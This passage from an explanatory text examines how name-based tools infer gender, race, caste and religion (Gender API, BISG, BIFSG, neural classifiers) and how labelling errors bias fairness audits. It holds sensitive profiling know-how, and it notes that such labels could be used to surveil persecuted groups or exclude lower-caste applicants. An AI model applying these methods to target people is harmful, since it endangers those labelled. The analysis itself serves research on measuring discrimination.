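*Performance of name-to-gender inference* found self-reports in an unusual place, the results of big-city marathons. It took the first 1,000 women and the first 1,000 men to finish in each of New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo and Dubai, and made up a shortage of women in Dubai with runners from Abu Dhabi. After it dropped one man whose name was missing, there were 11,999 runners of 137 nationalities. These are its results for Gender API without information on nationality:

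| Runner's own answer | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (6,000) | 5,262 | 723 | 15 |
| Man (5,999) | 280 | 5,697 | 22 |

This is a *confusion matrix*, a table showing the number or share of people in each true group who received each label. An analyst can calculate all the usual measures from it. Gender API labelled 11,962 of the 11,999 runners, so its coverage was 99.7 per cent. It labelled 10,959 of them correctly, so its conditional accuracy was 91.6 per cent. It misgendered 12 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men. Because it mistook more women for men than men for women, only 46 per cent of the people it labelled were labelled as women, when the true figure was 50 per cent.

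Tools differ in whether they mislabel more men or more women, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. In VanHelene and colleagues' data, Genderize.io labelled 401 men as women and 362 women as men. These errors almost cancelled out, so the total number of women was nearly right even though 763 people were given the wrong gender. The R package *gender*, using American birth records, labelled 489 men as women and only 101 women as men. The name it got wrong most often was Jan, which is mostly a female name in those records.

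Analysts need a separate confusion matrix for each group they compare, and for any group likely to have ambiguous names. Among the marathon runners, Genderize.io gave a wrong label or none to 2.4 per cent of Europeans and 17.3 per cent of Asians. For NamSor, the most accurate of the three tools tested, the figures were 0.4 and 12.8 per cent. Failure rates can also be high outside Asia, as Gender API failed on 28 per cent of the Ethiopian runners.

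An overall error rate from one population is a poor guide to the rate in another with a different mix of names. If Genderize.io had the same error rates at a conference where 10 per cent of the speakers were Asian and the rest European, it would fail on about 4 per cent of all speakers. If half were Asian, it would fail on about 10 per cent. The error rate for each group would be the same at both conferences, but a researcher who applied the first conference's overall rate to the second would understate the errors by more than half.

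The ranking of tools can also change with the population, so the best tool in one country may not be the best for an international study. Sebo (2021), in *Performance of gender detection tools*, tested them on 6,131 physicians in Switzerland. Gender API did best, with a wrong or missing label for 1.8 per cent, while Genderize.io failed on 17.7 per cent, mostly by returning no label. Among the marathon runners, Gender API came last of the three tools, with 8.7 per cent, slightly behind Genderize.io with 8.0 per cent.

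Error rates for a specific group seem to transfer better. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, Genderize.io misgendered 43 per cent of Chinese women and 13 per cent of Chinese men, or 28 per cent in a group with equal numbers of each. It failed on 26 per cent of the Chinese marathon runners, who were probably about half women. The two figures are close, although one comes from social scientists and the other from fast runners. But this is only one comparison, and companies change their data without notice, so a published rate is at best a reason to expect trouble with a group. Lockhart and colleagues recommend surveying some of the target population.

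Such a survey needs enough replies from each group. If a tool misgenders 10 of 100 women who reply, the true rate could plausibly be from 5 to 18 per cent. Karimi and colleagues' figure of 11 per cent accuracy for South Korea came from only 27 people. A random sample of a mostly European list might contain even fewer Koreans. The analyst should therefore invite extra people from the groups where errors are most likely, then weight the results to match the full list.

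The names in the test should also have the same format as those in the study. Genderize.io labelled none of the two-part names when VanHelene and colleagues put a space in them, as in "jean pierre", but labelled 76 per cent correctly when they joined the parts, as in "jeanpierre". For three of the marathons, the researchers treated the first word of each name as the first name. If any of those lists put the family name first, as is customary in China and Japan, some of the errors on Asian runners may have come from looking up their surnames.

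## Inferring race, ethnicity, caste and religion

Surnames seldom reveal gender, but they are the main evidence American tools use to infer race. Software may mistake a woman called Zhang Wei for a man because of her given name, but her surname clearly suggests Chinese ancestry. Black and White Americans, however, share many surnames. The U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States Has Changed* (2026) notes that last names cluster by racial and Hispanic-origin group, but more in some groups than in others. This unevenness largely determines whose race the tools get wrong.

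### Combining a surname with an address

The standard American method for inferring race is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence to estimate the probability that they are of each race. Health researchers developed it in the late 2000s, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later adopted it to look for discrimination in lending.

BISG needs a table of surnames by race and a table of places by race. The latest surname table, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026), covers the 156,621 last names that occurred at least 100 times. The table of places gives the number of people of each race in every area, down to a single city block. Both list "Hispanic" as a category alongside White, Black and Asian, although the census asks about Hispanic origin in a separate question.

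By Bayes' theorem,

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race) × P(surname, place | race)

where the vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". BISG assumes that surname and place are independent among people of the same race. The last term then splits into P(surname | race) × P(place | race). By Bayes' theorem again, P(race) × P(surname | race) is proportional to P(race | surname), which comes straight from the surname table. The result is

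P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The analyst calculates this product for each race, then divides each product by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

In an invented example, 60 per cent of people with a certain surname are Black and 40 per cent are White, and a neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 4 in every 10,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for Black and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for White. Dividing 0.6 by the total of 2.2 gives a 27 per cent probability that a resident with this surname is Black. The surname alone gave 60 per cent, so adding the address changes the more likely label from Black to White.

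The place term is the share of each race that lives in the neighbourhood, which is easy to confuse with the neighbourhood's racial make-up. If the country has five times as many White people as Black people, this neighbourhood has 20 White residents for every Black one. An analyst who multiplied by 20 instead of 4 would count the larger number of White Americans twice, because the surname table already reflects it, and would get 7 per cent instead of 27.

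If a surname is not in the table, BISG can use only the address. Li (2023) warns in *Can We Trust Race Prediction?* that the missing surnames include many African and Eastern European ones, such as Jurczewsky, Semuyaba and Ng'ethe.

BISG produces probabilities, but many analysts keep only each person's most likely race. *ℓBISG* (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026) compared this approach with averaging the probabilities, using Florida's voter register, which records self-reported race. Assigning each voter the most likely race overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2. Averaging the probabilities understated the White and Black shares by only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

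### When surname and place are related

*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) uses two surnames to explain the independence assumption. Under the assumption, knowing that a White person's surname is Smith doesn't help us predict where they live. The assumption fails for Asian people named Gupta, who are more likely than Asian people overall to live in the eastern United States. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points out that family ties can also break the assumption, because relatives who share a surname may live near each other.

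The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 80 per cent of people with a certain Spanish surname are Hispanic and 20 per cent are Asian, all of them Filipino. Suppose also that one neighbourhood is home to eight times as large a share of the country's Asian population as of its Hispanic population. BISG gives a resident with this surname a 67 per cent chance of being Asian (1.6 out of a total of 2.4). But if all the Asian residents there have Chinese ancestry, probably none of them has the surname, and the resident is almost certainly Hispanic. BISG makes this error because it assumes that Asian people are equally likely to have the surname wherever they live.

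Researchers can measure such errors where voters report their race. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) took its surname and place figures from the Florida and North Carolina voter registers, then tested BISG on the same voters. The inputs were exact, so any remaining error had to come from the independence assumption.

Chasalow and colleagues used registers from the same two states to check how far names vary by place within a racial group. Differences between counties explained at most 0.61 per cent of the variation in names, beyond what chance would produce. This is reassuring for comparisons between counties, but less so for the single blocks that BISG often uses, because relatives who live next door to each other hardly affect a county's figures.

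### First names and letter patterns

Black and White Americans differ more in their first names than in their surnames, so adding first names should help tell them apart. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) multiplies the BISG product by P(first name | race). This assumes that first names are also independent of surname and place among people of the same race.

For years, data on first names were hard to find, so most users relied on a list from mortgage applications, in which 83 per cent of the people were White and 4 per cent were Black. Li tested BIFSG with this list on 200,000 small-business owners who had reported their race when they took out a government loan during the pandemic. Li chose the sample to match the racial make-up of the United States. BIFSG could label 54 per cent of the Black borrowers and 84 per cent of the White ones.

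Neural networks can label any name because they learn from sequences of letters. Li's network first turns letters into numbers, so "smith" becomes 19, 13, 9, 20, 8. It processes the numbers forwards and backwards, keeping a running summary of the letters so far, and then outputs a probability for each of four groups. The network is trained on millions of voters, and after each batch the software adjusts it to bring its output closer to the recorded races. Many Hispanic surnames end in "-dez", for example, so a trained network can recognise an unfamiliar surname with that ending as probably Hispanic.

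Several free tools work this way. *Predicting Race and Ethnicity From the Sequence of Characters in a Name* (2018) describes the network behind ethnicolr, which processes names two letters at a time and was trained on Florida voter data. *Predicting Ethnicity from Names with rethnicity* (Xie, 2021) used data from the same state but rebalanced it to improve accuracy for minority groups. *raceBERT* (Parasurama, 2021) used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and reported gains of 15 to 17 per cent for non-White names on a score that combines missed people and false labels. Li's package, pyethnicity, was trained on voter data from all 50 states.

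These are Li's results for the Black borrowers in the sample:

| Tool | Black borrowers labelled Black | "Black" labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| BISG | 64% | 69% |
| BIFSG, mortgage list | 33% | 70% |
| BIFSG, Li's larger list | 60% | 71% |
| ethnicolr | 47% | 67% |
| rethnicity | 76% | 39% |
| Li's network, names only | 71% | 59% |
| Li's network, names and postal area | 85% | 66% |

The first column counts people without a label as failures, which is why BIFSG does so badly with the mortgage list. Even with Li's list, drawn from 51 million voter records, BIFSG identified slightly fewer Black borrowers than BISG. An analyst could use BIFSG where possible and BISG for the rest.

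Rethnicity found many more of the Black borrowers than ethnicolr did, but most of the people it labelled Black were not Black. Rebalancing the training data probably caused this. When a network trained on equal numbers of Black and White people is applied to a population with far more White people, it will too often label people Black if they have names that both groups use. Li also rebalanced the training data, and adding the postal area reduced the problem.

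Li's network also learned mostly from labels that were not self-reports. Only about 16 per cent of the 158 million voter records had a self-reported race, and for the rest Li converted the "ethnicity" listed by a voter-data company. If the company had inferred some of these ethnicities from names, the network was partly learning to reproduce another tool's predictions. The test did use self-reports, and some of the errors would be hard for anyone to avoid. For example, borrowers called Felicia Gray and Karen Ross had described themselves as Asian, and one called Surinder Kaur as White.

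The Census Bureau's 2026 release should improve BIFSG, because it breaks down 53,615 first names by race. Chasalow and colleagues used these data with BIFSG to estimate what share of each racial group had registered as Democrats. Adding first names to BISG reduced the typical error in five of eight tests. It increased the error for Black voters, the group that first names were meant to help most, in both Florida and North Carolina.

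*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters. BIFSG labelled 91 per cent of the White voters White, but only 65 per cent of the Black voters Black. It labelled nearly all the other Black voters White.

Some researchers use photographs as well as names. Barnes, Ellis-Einhorn and colleagues (2026), who labelled the gender of computer science faculty, also labelled their race. They accepted confident labels from ethnicolr and a similar tool, and used students' judgements of photographs for everyone else. The results matched the self-reported race of 733 out of 797 people, or 92 per cent. That figure might be lower elsewhere, since most computer science faculty in the United States are White, East Asian or Indian.

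### Whose race the tools get wrong

Lockhart and colleagues asked the social scientists in their survey about race and ethnicity as well as gender. They compared the answers with labels from predictrace, two versions of ethnicolr, and wru, a BISG program that in this case used only names. Overall accuracy ranged from 47 to 86 per cent.

Predictrace was the most accurate. It misclassified fewer than 10 per cent of the White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean respondents, but 55 to 80 per cent of those who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African, or who described themselves as "Other".

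The true error rates are probably higher, because Lockhart and colleagues deliberately scored the tools leniently. They counted a label as correct if it matched any category the respondent had chosen. Predictrace labels first names and surnames separately, and either label could match. If it labeled someone's first name White and their surname Asian, the result was scored as correct whether the person was White or Asian. People who received no label were excluded.

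Chinese respondents had some of the highest error rates for gender but some of the lowest for race, because most romanised Chinese surnames are easy to tell apart from those of other racial groups.

The error rate for race was under 10 per cent for Asian respondents as a whole, which hides a high rate for Filipino respondents. Many Filipinos have Spanish names, and Li expects tools to label someone called Maria Cruz Santos as Hispanic. Errors for Middle Eastern and North African respondents arise partly because the census surname table has no category for them, so a tool with the same categories can't label them correctly.

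Women and men had similar error rates for race, but marriage may explain more of the errors for women. Among the people whose race predictrace got wrong, 15 per cent of women and 7 per cent of men had published under different last names. Someone who takes a spouse's surname may end up with one that is typical of another racial group.

### Shared surnames and cut-offs

Many Black and White Americans have the same surnames because of slavery. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski, Murray and colleagues, 2021) describes how slaveholders imposed names on the people they enslaved. When slaveholders sold members of a family to different places, the relatives often kept their names in the hope of finding each other again. Some of these names, such as Washington and Monroe, were those of presidents. Distinctively Black first names became popular after the 1960s,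 especially in segregated neighbourhoods.

The surname Washington is unusual because 92 per cent of the people who have it are Black. Most surnames shared by Black and White Americans belong mainly to White people, because White Americans outnumber Black Americans by almost five to one. If the same proportion of each group has a certain surname, more than 80 per cent of the Black and White people with it are White. A tool that uses only surnames and picks the most likely race will label every Black person with that surname as White.

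Raising the cut-off to 90 per cent would remove everyone with this surname from the data. But many other surnames are more than 90 per cent White, while few are more than 90 per cent Black, so the data would still contain too many White people and too few Black people.

Kozlowski and colleagues measured this effect using the names of 1.6 million authors based in the United States. They compared cut-offs with fractional counting, which splits each author between groups. An author called Lee, for example, counts as 44 per cent Asian, 37 per cent White, 17 per cent Black and 2 per cent Hispanic. With a 90 per cent cut-off, all seven of their methods gave a much smaller share of Black authors than fractional counting did, and most gave a larger share of White authors. Lower cut-offs also undercounted Black authors. The researchers advise against using any cut-off for race.

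Fractional counting is an imperfect standard because it assumes, for example, that authors called Lee have the same racial make-up as all Americans called Lee. If Black Americans are less likely to become scientific authors than White Americans with the same surname, fractional counting overestimates the number of Black authors. The cut-offs would then miss fewer Black authors than the comparison suggests, but they would still favour White authors for the reason above.

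The researchers also had two people look up 300 of the authors and judge their race from photographs and other information online. The label "Asian" was usually right even for names given a probability of only 70 to 79 per cent, while "Black" was reliable only at 90 per cent or more. A single cut-off is therefore more accurate for some groups than for others.

Using addresses, as BISG does, helps to identify Black people who live in mostly Black areas but not those who live elsewhere, so the Black people whom BISG labels correctly are not a random sample of Black Americans. Li expects almost any tool to label a Black New Yorker called Mary Williams as White. Lockhart and colleagues cite research that found errors in inferred race to be closely related to income, education and neighbourhood, especially when the tool used location.

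### Caste in India

In India, caste is often the most important social division. In *Decoding Demographic un-fairness from Indian Names*, Vahini, Bantupalli and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to infer caste and gender. They used school and entrance examination records and electoral rolls, which together contained more than 7.6 million different names.

Most Western tools split a name into a given name and a surname, which often fails in India. The same person might be Jolly Abraham in one state and Abraham Jolly in another. The given name of former president Avul Pakir Jainulabdeen Abdul Kalam was Abdul, the fourth of his five names. A woman's full name may include her father's. The researchers therefore gave the networks the whole name.

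The best networks inferred gender correctly for 92 to 97 per cent of names, depending on the dataset. On the hardest set of 500 names, the best network scored 94 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for Onograph, the best of three commercial tools, and 50 per cent for Genderize.io. But networks trained on examination records were right for only about 78 per cent of the names on the electoral rolls. The researchers attribute this to the small number of people from India's north-eastern states in the examination records.

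Caste was much harder to infer. The records of an engineering entrance examination placed candidates either in the "general" category or in one of several groups for which the government reserves places because of past discrimination. The researchers merged the reserved groups and used the networks to classify each candidate as "general" or "reserved". The best accuracy was 73 per cent from the name alone and 75 per cent with the candidate's state added. How good these results are depends on the sizes of the two categories. If 70 per cent of the names were "general", labelling everyone "general" would be right 70 per cent of the time.

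Vahini and colleagues nevertheless applied their model to 4 million users of Koo, an Indian social network. They measured each user's "voice" as followers multiplied by posts, and found that men had 3.59 times as much as women, and the general category 10.47 times as much as the reserved one. They concluded that a random message was 37.58 times more likely to come from an upper-caste man than from a lower-caste woman. That figure appears to be 3.59 × 10.47, which would be valid only if the gap between men and women were the same in both caste categories. It also depends on follower counts, not just messages, and on caste labels that were wrong for about a quarter of the names in the original test. The study is good evidence that names carry some information about caste, but weak evidence about the size of the gap on Koo.

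### Religion in Indonesia and Lebanon

Names can also indicate religion, but how they do so depends on the place. Lockhart and colleagues describe a model built for Indramayu, an Indonesian regency (a type of district). Parents there choose between Javanese, Indonesian and Arabic names, and their choice is a strong sign of how religious they are. The model works well in Indramayu but would be useless in a country where almost everyone has an Arabic name. It also most directly measures the parents' religiosity, which the child may not share.

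Few countries have a table of names by religion or ethnic group, so Chasalow and colleagues devised a form of BISG that needs only lists of typical names. They ask a language model for up to 1,000 surnames typical of each group. Software then compares every surname in the data with these lists and sorts them into clusters. The researchers estimate how common each cluster is in each group by comparing where the names occur with where the groups live.

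For example, suppose that group A makes up 80 per cent of the north of a country and 20 per cent of the south, and that everyone else belongs to group B. In the north, 34 per cent of people have a surname from a certain cluster, and in the south 16 per cent do. If *a* and *b* are the shares of groups A and B with such a surname, then

0.8*a* + 0.2*b* = 0.34

0.2*a* + 0.8*b* = 0.16

The solution is *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, a northerner with one of these surnames then has a 94 per cent chance of belonging to group A (0.32 out of 0.34), and a southerner has a 50 per cent chance. The calculation assumes that members of group A are as likely to have such a surname in the north as in the south, which is a weaker version of BISG's independence assumption.

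The researchers tested the method on 3.66 million Lebanese voters whose religious sect appears on the electoral register. It worked well for Sunnis, Shias and Druze, but less well for the smaller Christian sects, which share surnames with larger ones. When they set it to find 61 per cent of the Roman Catholics, only 47 per cent of the people it selected were Roman Catholic. Among voters with an estimated 98 per cent chance of being Armenian Orthodox, only 75 per cent were. Most of the others were Armenian Catholics or Protestants, because an Armenian surname indicates Armenian ancestry but not which church a person belongs to.

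Much of the accuracy came from location, since a single sect dominates most Lebanese towns and villages. The researchers had to calculate each sect's share of the local population from the register itself, because Lebanon has not held a census since 1932. Their results therefore don't show how well the method would work in a country without a record of where each sect lives.

### American categories and dangerous labels

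Tools built on American data can give people elsewhere labels that mean little to them. Under the categories of the 2020 US census, most Lebanese people would be White and nearly all Indians would be Asian. These labels don't distinguish the sects among which Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats or the castes for which India reserves university places. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, 5.9 per cent of respondents wrote their own description instead of choosing an American category, and another 2.9 per cent skipped the question. The researchers excluded both groups from the error rates for race, so those rates apply only to people who chose one of the categories.

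Even in the United States, the categories do not fit everyone consistently. Kozlowski and colleagues cite research finding that 6.1 per cent of the population gave a different race or ethnicity in 2010 than in 2000. Barnes and colleagues followed the census categories, except that they divided "Asian" into East, South and Southeast Asian.

Local categories are more informative but can be more dangerous. Gautam and colleagues warn that labelling members of persecuted ethnic or religious groups can endanger them, particularly if a government uses the labels for surveillance. An employer who wanted to avoid hiring people from lower castes could use the same kind of model that Vahini and colleagues built to study discrimination.

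Population totals can be sensitive too. Lebanon divides its parliamentary seats equally between Christians and Muslims. When politicians agreed on this division in 1989, unofficial estimates already put the Muslim share of the population at about 70 per cent. According to Chasalow and colleagues, one reason the country has not held another census is fear of renewed sectarian conflict. Estimates based on names could provide the figures it has avoided collecting.

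This kind of labelling used to be difficult in most countries because they lacked name tables. Now a language model can produce a list of typical surnames for almost any group. Such lists are often inaccurate, which can also endanger people outside the group. Only 8 per cent of the Lebanese voters with a surname on the Roman Catholic list were Roman Catholic, so anyone using the list to target Roman Catholics would select more than eleven other people for each Roman Catholic.

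## How wrong labels distort a fairness audit

A fairness audit compares how a system treats different groups, so the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to. If the auditor infers this from names, some of the guesses will be wrong, and those people's results will count towards the wrong group's average. This often makes the gap between groups look smaller than it is, but it can also make the gap look larger.

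### A hiring audit

A hypothetical employer receives applications from 500 women and 500 men, and hires 20 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. An auditor who doesn't know the applicants' genders runs their first names through a tool that infers gender. It labels 43 per cent of the women as men and 13 per cent of the men as women, the rates at which Genderize.io misgendered Chinese respondents in the survey by Lockhart and colleagues. The tool labels everyone, so missing labels don't add a separate bias.

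If the tool is equally likely to mislabel successful and unsuccessful applicants, the average result will be:

| | Labelled "woman" | Labelled "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 285 (57 hired) | 215 (43 hired) |
| Men | 65 (19.5 hired) | 435 (130.5 hired) |
| Total | 350 (76.5 hired) | 650 (173.5 hired) |
| Hiring rate | 21.9% | 26.7% |

The auditor sees only the last two rows. The true gap of 10 percentage points has shrunk to 4.8.

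US guidelines on employee selection generally treat a hiring rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This employer hires women at only 0.67 times the rate of men, but it appears to pass because the measured ratio is 0.82. With these error rates, women's true hiring rate would have to fall below 64 per cent of men's before the measured ratio fell below four-fifths.

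The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, wants to rescind these guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October 2026 that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable in July set the change for January 2027, and it would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. Wrong labels would cause the same problem with any other threshold.

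### Why the gap shrinks

Let *w* be the share of women the employer hires and *m* the share of men. Among the people labelled "woman", a fraction *p* really are women, so their hiring rate is *pw* + (1 − *p*)*m*. Among the people labelled "man", a fraction *q* are women, so their hiring rate is *qw* + (1 − *q*)*m*. Subtracting the first rate from the second leaves (*m* − *w*) × (*p* − *q*), or

measured gap = true gap × [P(woman | labelled woman) − P(woman | labelled man)]

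In the example, *p* is 285/350, or 0.81, and *q* is 215/650, or 0.33. The difference is 0.48, which turns 10 points into 4.8.

Statisticians call this shrinking *attenuation*. The term in square brackets is 1 when the labels are perfect, so the audit measures the gap correctly. If the labels are random, both labelled groups contain the same mix of women and men, so the term is 0 and the audit finds no gap, however badly the employer treats women.

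The formula also implies that when the true gap is zero, the measured gap is zero too. If the formula always held, wrong labels could hide discrimination but could not make it appear where there was none, and an auditor who found a gap could be confident that the true gap was at least as large.

### When the errors are related to being hired

The formula holds only if, within each gender, the tool's errors are unrelated to being hired. Women it labels as men must have the same 20 per cent chance of being hired as other women, and men it labels as women must have the same 30 per cent chance as other men. This condition can easily fail, because a name can affect both the label and the hiring decision.

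Suppose recruiters see only the applicants' names and infer gender from them exactly as the tool does. They hire 20 per cent of the 350 people whose names look female and 30 per cent of the 650 whose names look male, so the audit measures a gap of 10 percentage points. But 215 women have names that look male and are hired at the higher rate, while 65 men have names that look female and are hired at the lower one. The employer actually hires 24.3 per cent of the women and 28.7 per cent of the men. The true gap is 4.4 points, which the wrong labels have more than doubled. They also make the employer appear to fail the four-fifths guideline, because the measured ratio of women's to men's hiring rates is 0.67 when the true ratio is 0.85.

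An audit of CV screening concerns how recruiters read names, so 10 points is the right answer there, but it is wrong as a measure of how women and men fare.

Labelling errors can also hide more of a gap than the formula predicts if they are related to hiring. The employer in the earlier example hires 100 of the 500 women and 150 of the 500 men. If most of the mislabelled applicants are Chinese and the employer seldom hires Chinese people, it might hire only 20 of the 215 women labelled as men and 5 of the 65 men labelled as women. The other 80 women and 145 men it hires have correct labels. The measured rates are then 24.3 per cent for women and 25.4 per cent for men, so the gap almost disappears. If it hired only 10 of those 215 women and 90 of the others, the rates would be 27.1 and 23.8 per cent, and the employer would seem to favour women.

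### Cut-offs and probabilities

Errors of this kind became a political issue in the United States after the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG, which infers race from surname and address, to support a $98 million penalty against a car lender. Republican staff in Congress called the bureau's work "junk science". Tests on mortgage data, where applicants' race was known, had found that using inferred race tended to exaggerate racial gaps, but nobody knew why. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this in *Fairness Under Unawareness*.

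The usual way to estimate a gap between groups is to label people whose estimated probability of belonging to a group reaches a cut-off, drop anyone who does not reach it for any group, and compare average outcomes between the labelled groups.

The alternative is a form of fractional counting, in which each person's weight in a group is the probability of belonging to it. The estimated approval rate for a group is

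Σ (probability of belonging to the group × outcome) / Σ (probability of belonging to the group)

where the outcome is 1 for an approved loan and 0 for a refusal, and Σ means the sum over all applicants.

Chen and colleagues show how a cut-off can exaggerate a gap, using two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The rich one has 70 members of an advantaged group and 30 of a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 per cent for the advantaged group and 30 per cent for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. A tool that uses only addresses, with a cut-off of 50 per cent, labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged, so the measured gap is 100 points.

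Weighting gives the right answer here. Each rich applicant counts as 0.7 of an advantaged person and each poor applicant as 0.3, so the estimated approval rate for the advantaged group is 70 per cent.

### What makes the weighted estimate wrong

Weighting works in that case because the lender treats neighbours alike. In general, as the number of people grows, the error in a group's weighted rate approaches

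−E[Cov(*A*, *Y* | *Z*)] / P(*A*)

Here *A* is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, *Y* is the outcome, and *Z* is the information the tool uses, such as a name or address. P(*A*) is the group's share of the population, and E means the average over everyone. The covariance is positive if, among people with the same name or address, members of the group get loans more often than others.

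The weighted estimate divides an outcome among groups according to *Z* alone, so it can't detect that a lender prefers White applicants to their Black neighbours. It counts some White applicants' approvals as Black and some Black applicants' refusals as White, which makes the estimated approval rate too low for White applicants and too high for Black applicants. If the lender prefers Black applicants to their White neighbours, the errors are reversed. If the lender treats neighbours alike, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right.

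In the hiring audit, the tool in effect sorts names into two groups. Applicants in one group have an 81 per cent chance of being women, and those in the other have a 33 per cent chance. When recruiters look only at names, weighting applicants by these probabilities gives the true gap of 4.4 points, while assigning each applicant a single gender gives a gap of 10 points.

But weighting does worse than hard labels in the original audit, where the employer hires 20 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men, whatever kind of name they have. The average covariance between being a woman and being hired is −0.0197. Dividing this by women's share of the applicants, 0.5, and reversing the sign gives an error of +3.9 points for women, and the error for men is −3.9 points. The estimated hiring rates are therefore 23.9 per cent for women and 26.1 per cent for men. The true gap of 10 points shrinks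 to 2.1 with weighting, compared with 4.8 with hard labels.

Weighting can also exaggerate a gap. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the lender approves 70 per cent of the advantaged group and 80 per cent of the disadvantaged group in the rich neighbourhood, and 20 and 30 per cent in the poor one. The disadvantaged group has a higher approval rate in each neighbourhood but a lower rate overall, 45 per cent against 55, because most of its members live in the poor neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the cut-off gives an estimate of 46 points and weighting gives 18.4.

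### The mortgage test

Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which applicants had reported their race. The public records omit names, so they inferred race from each applicant's census tract, a small area with known demographics. In one tract in Autauga County, Alabama, for example, the adult population was 86 per cent White, 10 per cent Black, 2 per cent Hispanic and 1 per cent Asian or Pacific Islander, so they assigned those probabilities to every applicant from the tract.

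With cut-offs of 50, 80 and 90 per cent, the first method got the White approval rate about right but made the Black and Hispanic rates too low, so it exaggerated the gaps. Weighting made the gaps too small.

The cut-off exaggerated the gaps because lenders approved a smaller share of Black applicants in mostly Black areas than elsewhere, and likewise of Hispanic applicants in mostly Hispanic areas. The applicants it could label as Black or Hispanic were therefore those with the lowest approval rates. Weighting failed because most people lived in tracts where lenders approved White applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

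A higher cut-off made the exaggeration worse. Raising it from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 per cent, and those who still had one came from the most segregated places. At 50 per cent, the difference in approval rates between neighbours, which pulls the measured gap down, partly cancelled the difference between places, which pushes it up. That balance could easily be different for another lender, so 50 per cent isn't necessarily a safe choice.

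The errors were different for the gap between White and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants in the same data. The cut-off method overstated or understated this gap, depending on the cut-off, while weighting understated it only very slightly. The researchers attribute the difference to Asian and Pacific Islander applicants living in more mixed areas and having incomes closer to those of White applicants.

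The truth lay between the two methods' results for Black and Hispanic applicants, but it doesn't always. In the original hiring audit both results are too low, and in the second neighbourhood example both are too high. So besides running both methods, the auditor needs some evidence about how the system treats people whom the tool can't tell apart. A lender whose software sees only the applicant's income and address can probably provide that evidence, but an employer that interviews people probably can't.

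### Wrong labels in a regression

Auditors usually adjust differences between groups for other factors. Older drivers may pay less for insurance, for example, so if one racial group is older than another, part of the difference in what they pay reflects age. An auditor can use a regression to compare people of the same age across groups. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, published in March 2026, examines what happens when the race data in such a regression are inferred by a tool. This matters in practice because Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and New York's guidance to insurers both contemplate the use of inferred race.

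A regression gives each group a coefficient, which is the estimated difference between that group and a reference group, here White people. When the labels are wrong, each label's coefficient becomes a mixture of the true effects of all the groups that received the label. Before any controls for age or other factors, and ignoring random variation,

effect for a label = Σ (share of people with the label who belong to a group × true effect for that group)

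where the sum is over groups. The hiring rate *pw* + (1 − *p*)*m* is the same formula with two groups.

The study ran the regression twice on its 1.85 million North Carolina voters, once with their self-reported race and once with their BIFSG labels. The outcome was the quoted car insurance premium, using quotes for the 100 postal (ZIP) codes with the most voters. The quotes were monthly averages for an imaginary driver with good credit, a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord, and they varied only with ZIP code, age and gender. The study assigned each voter the matching quote, so the premiums are not what the voters paid.

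The differences from White voters, in dollars a month, were:

| Group | Self-reported race | Mixing of groups alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

For the middle column, the researchers replaced each voter's premium with the average for the voter's true racial group, then compared the inferred groups using these values. This isolates the effect of mixing because the tool's errors cannot be related to premiums within a race when everyone of that race has the same premium.

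The figure of $1.71 for Black voters reflects errors in both labels. Of the people labelled Black, 74 per cent were Black and 22 per cent were White. Their average premium was $2.08 above the true White average, when it should have been $2.66 above. Of the people labelled White, 11 per cent were Black. Together with the few members of other groups, they raised that label's average premium to $0.37 above the true White average. The measured gap is therefore $2.08 − $0.37, or $1.71.

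This kind of mixing can make a gap larger only when there are more than two groups. For example, if 40 per cent of the people labelled Black were Hispanic and the rest were Black, while everyone labelled White was White, the gap between the two labels would be $3.01 instead of $2.66, because Hispanic voters had the highest premiums.

The gap for Black voters rose to $3.42 with the actual premiums for a different reason. The tool's errors were related to premiums within each race, because both depend on where people live. BIFSG is more likely to label a person of any race Black if they live in a ZIP code with many Black residents. In the study, for every 100 more Black voters in a ZIP code of a given size, the tool labelled about 122 more people Black. If premiums are higher in such places, the tool disproportionately labels people with high premiums Black, including some White people, while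 it often labels Black people in places with lower premiums White.

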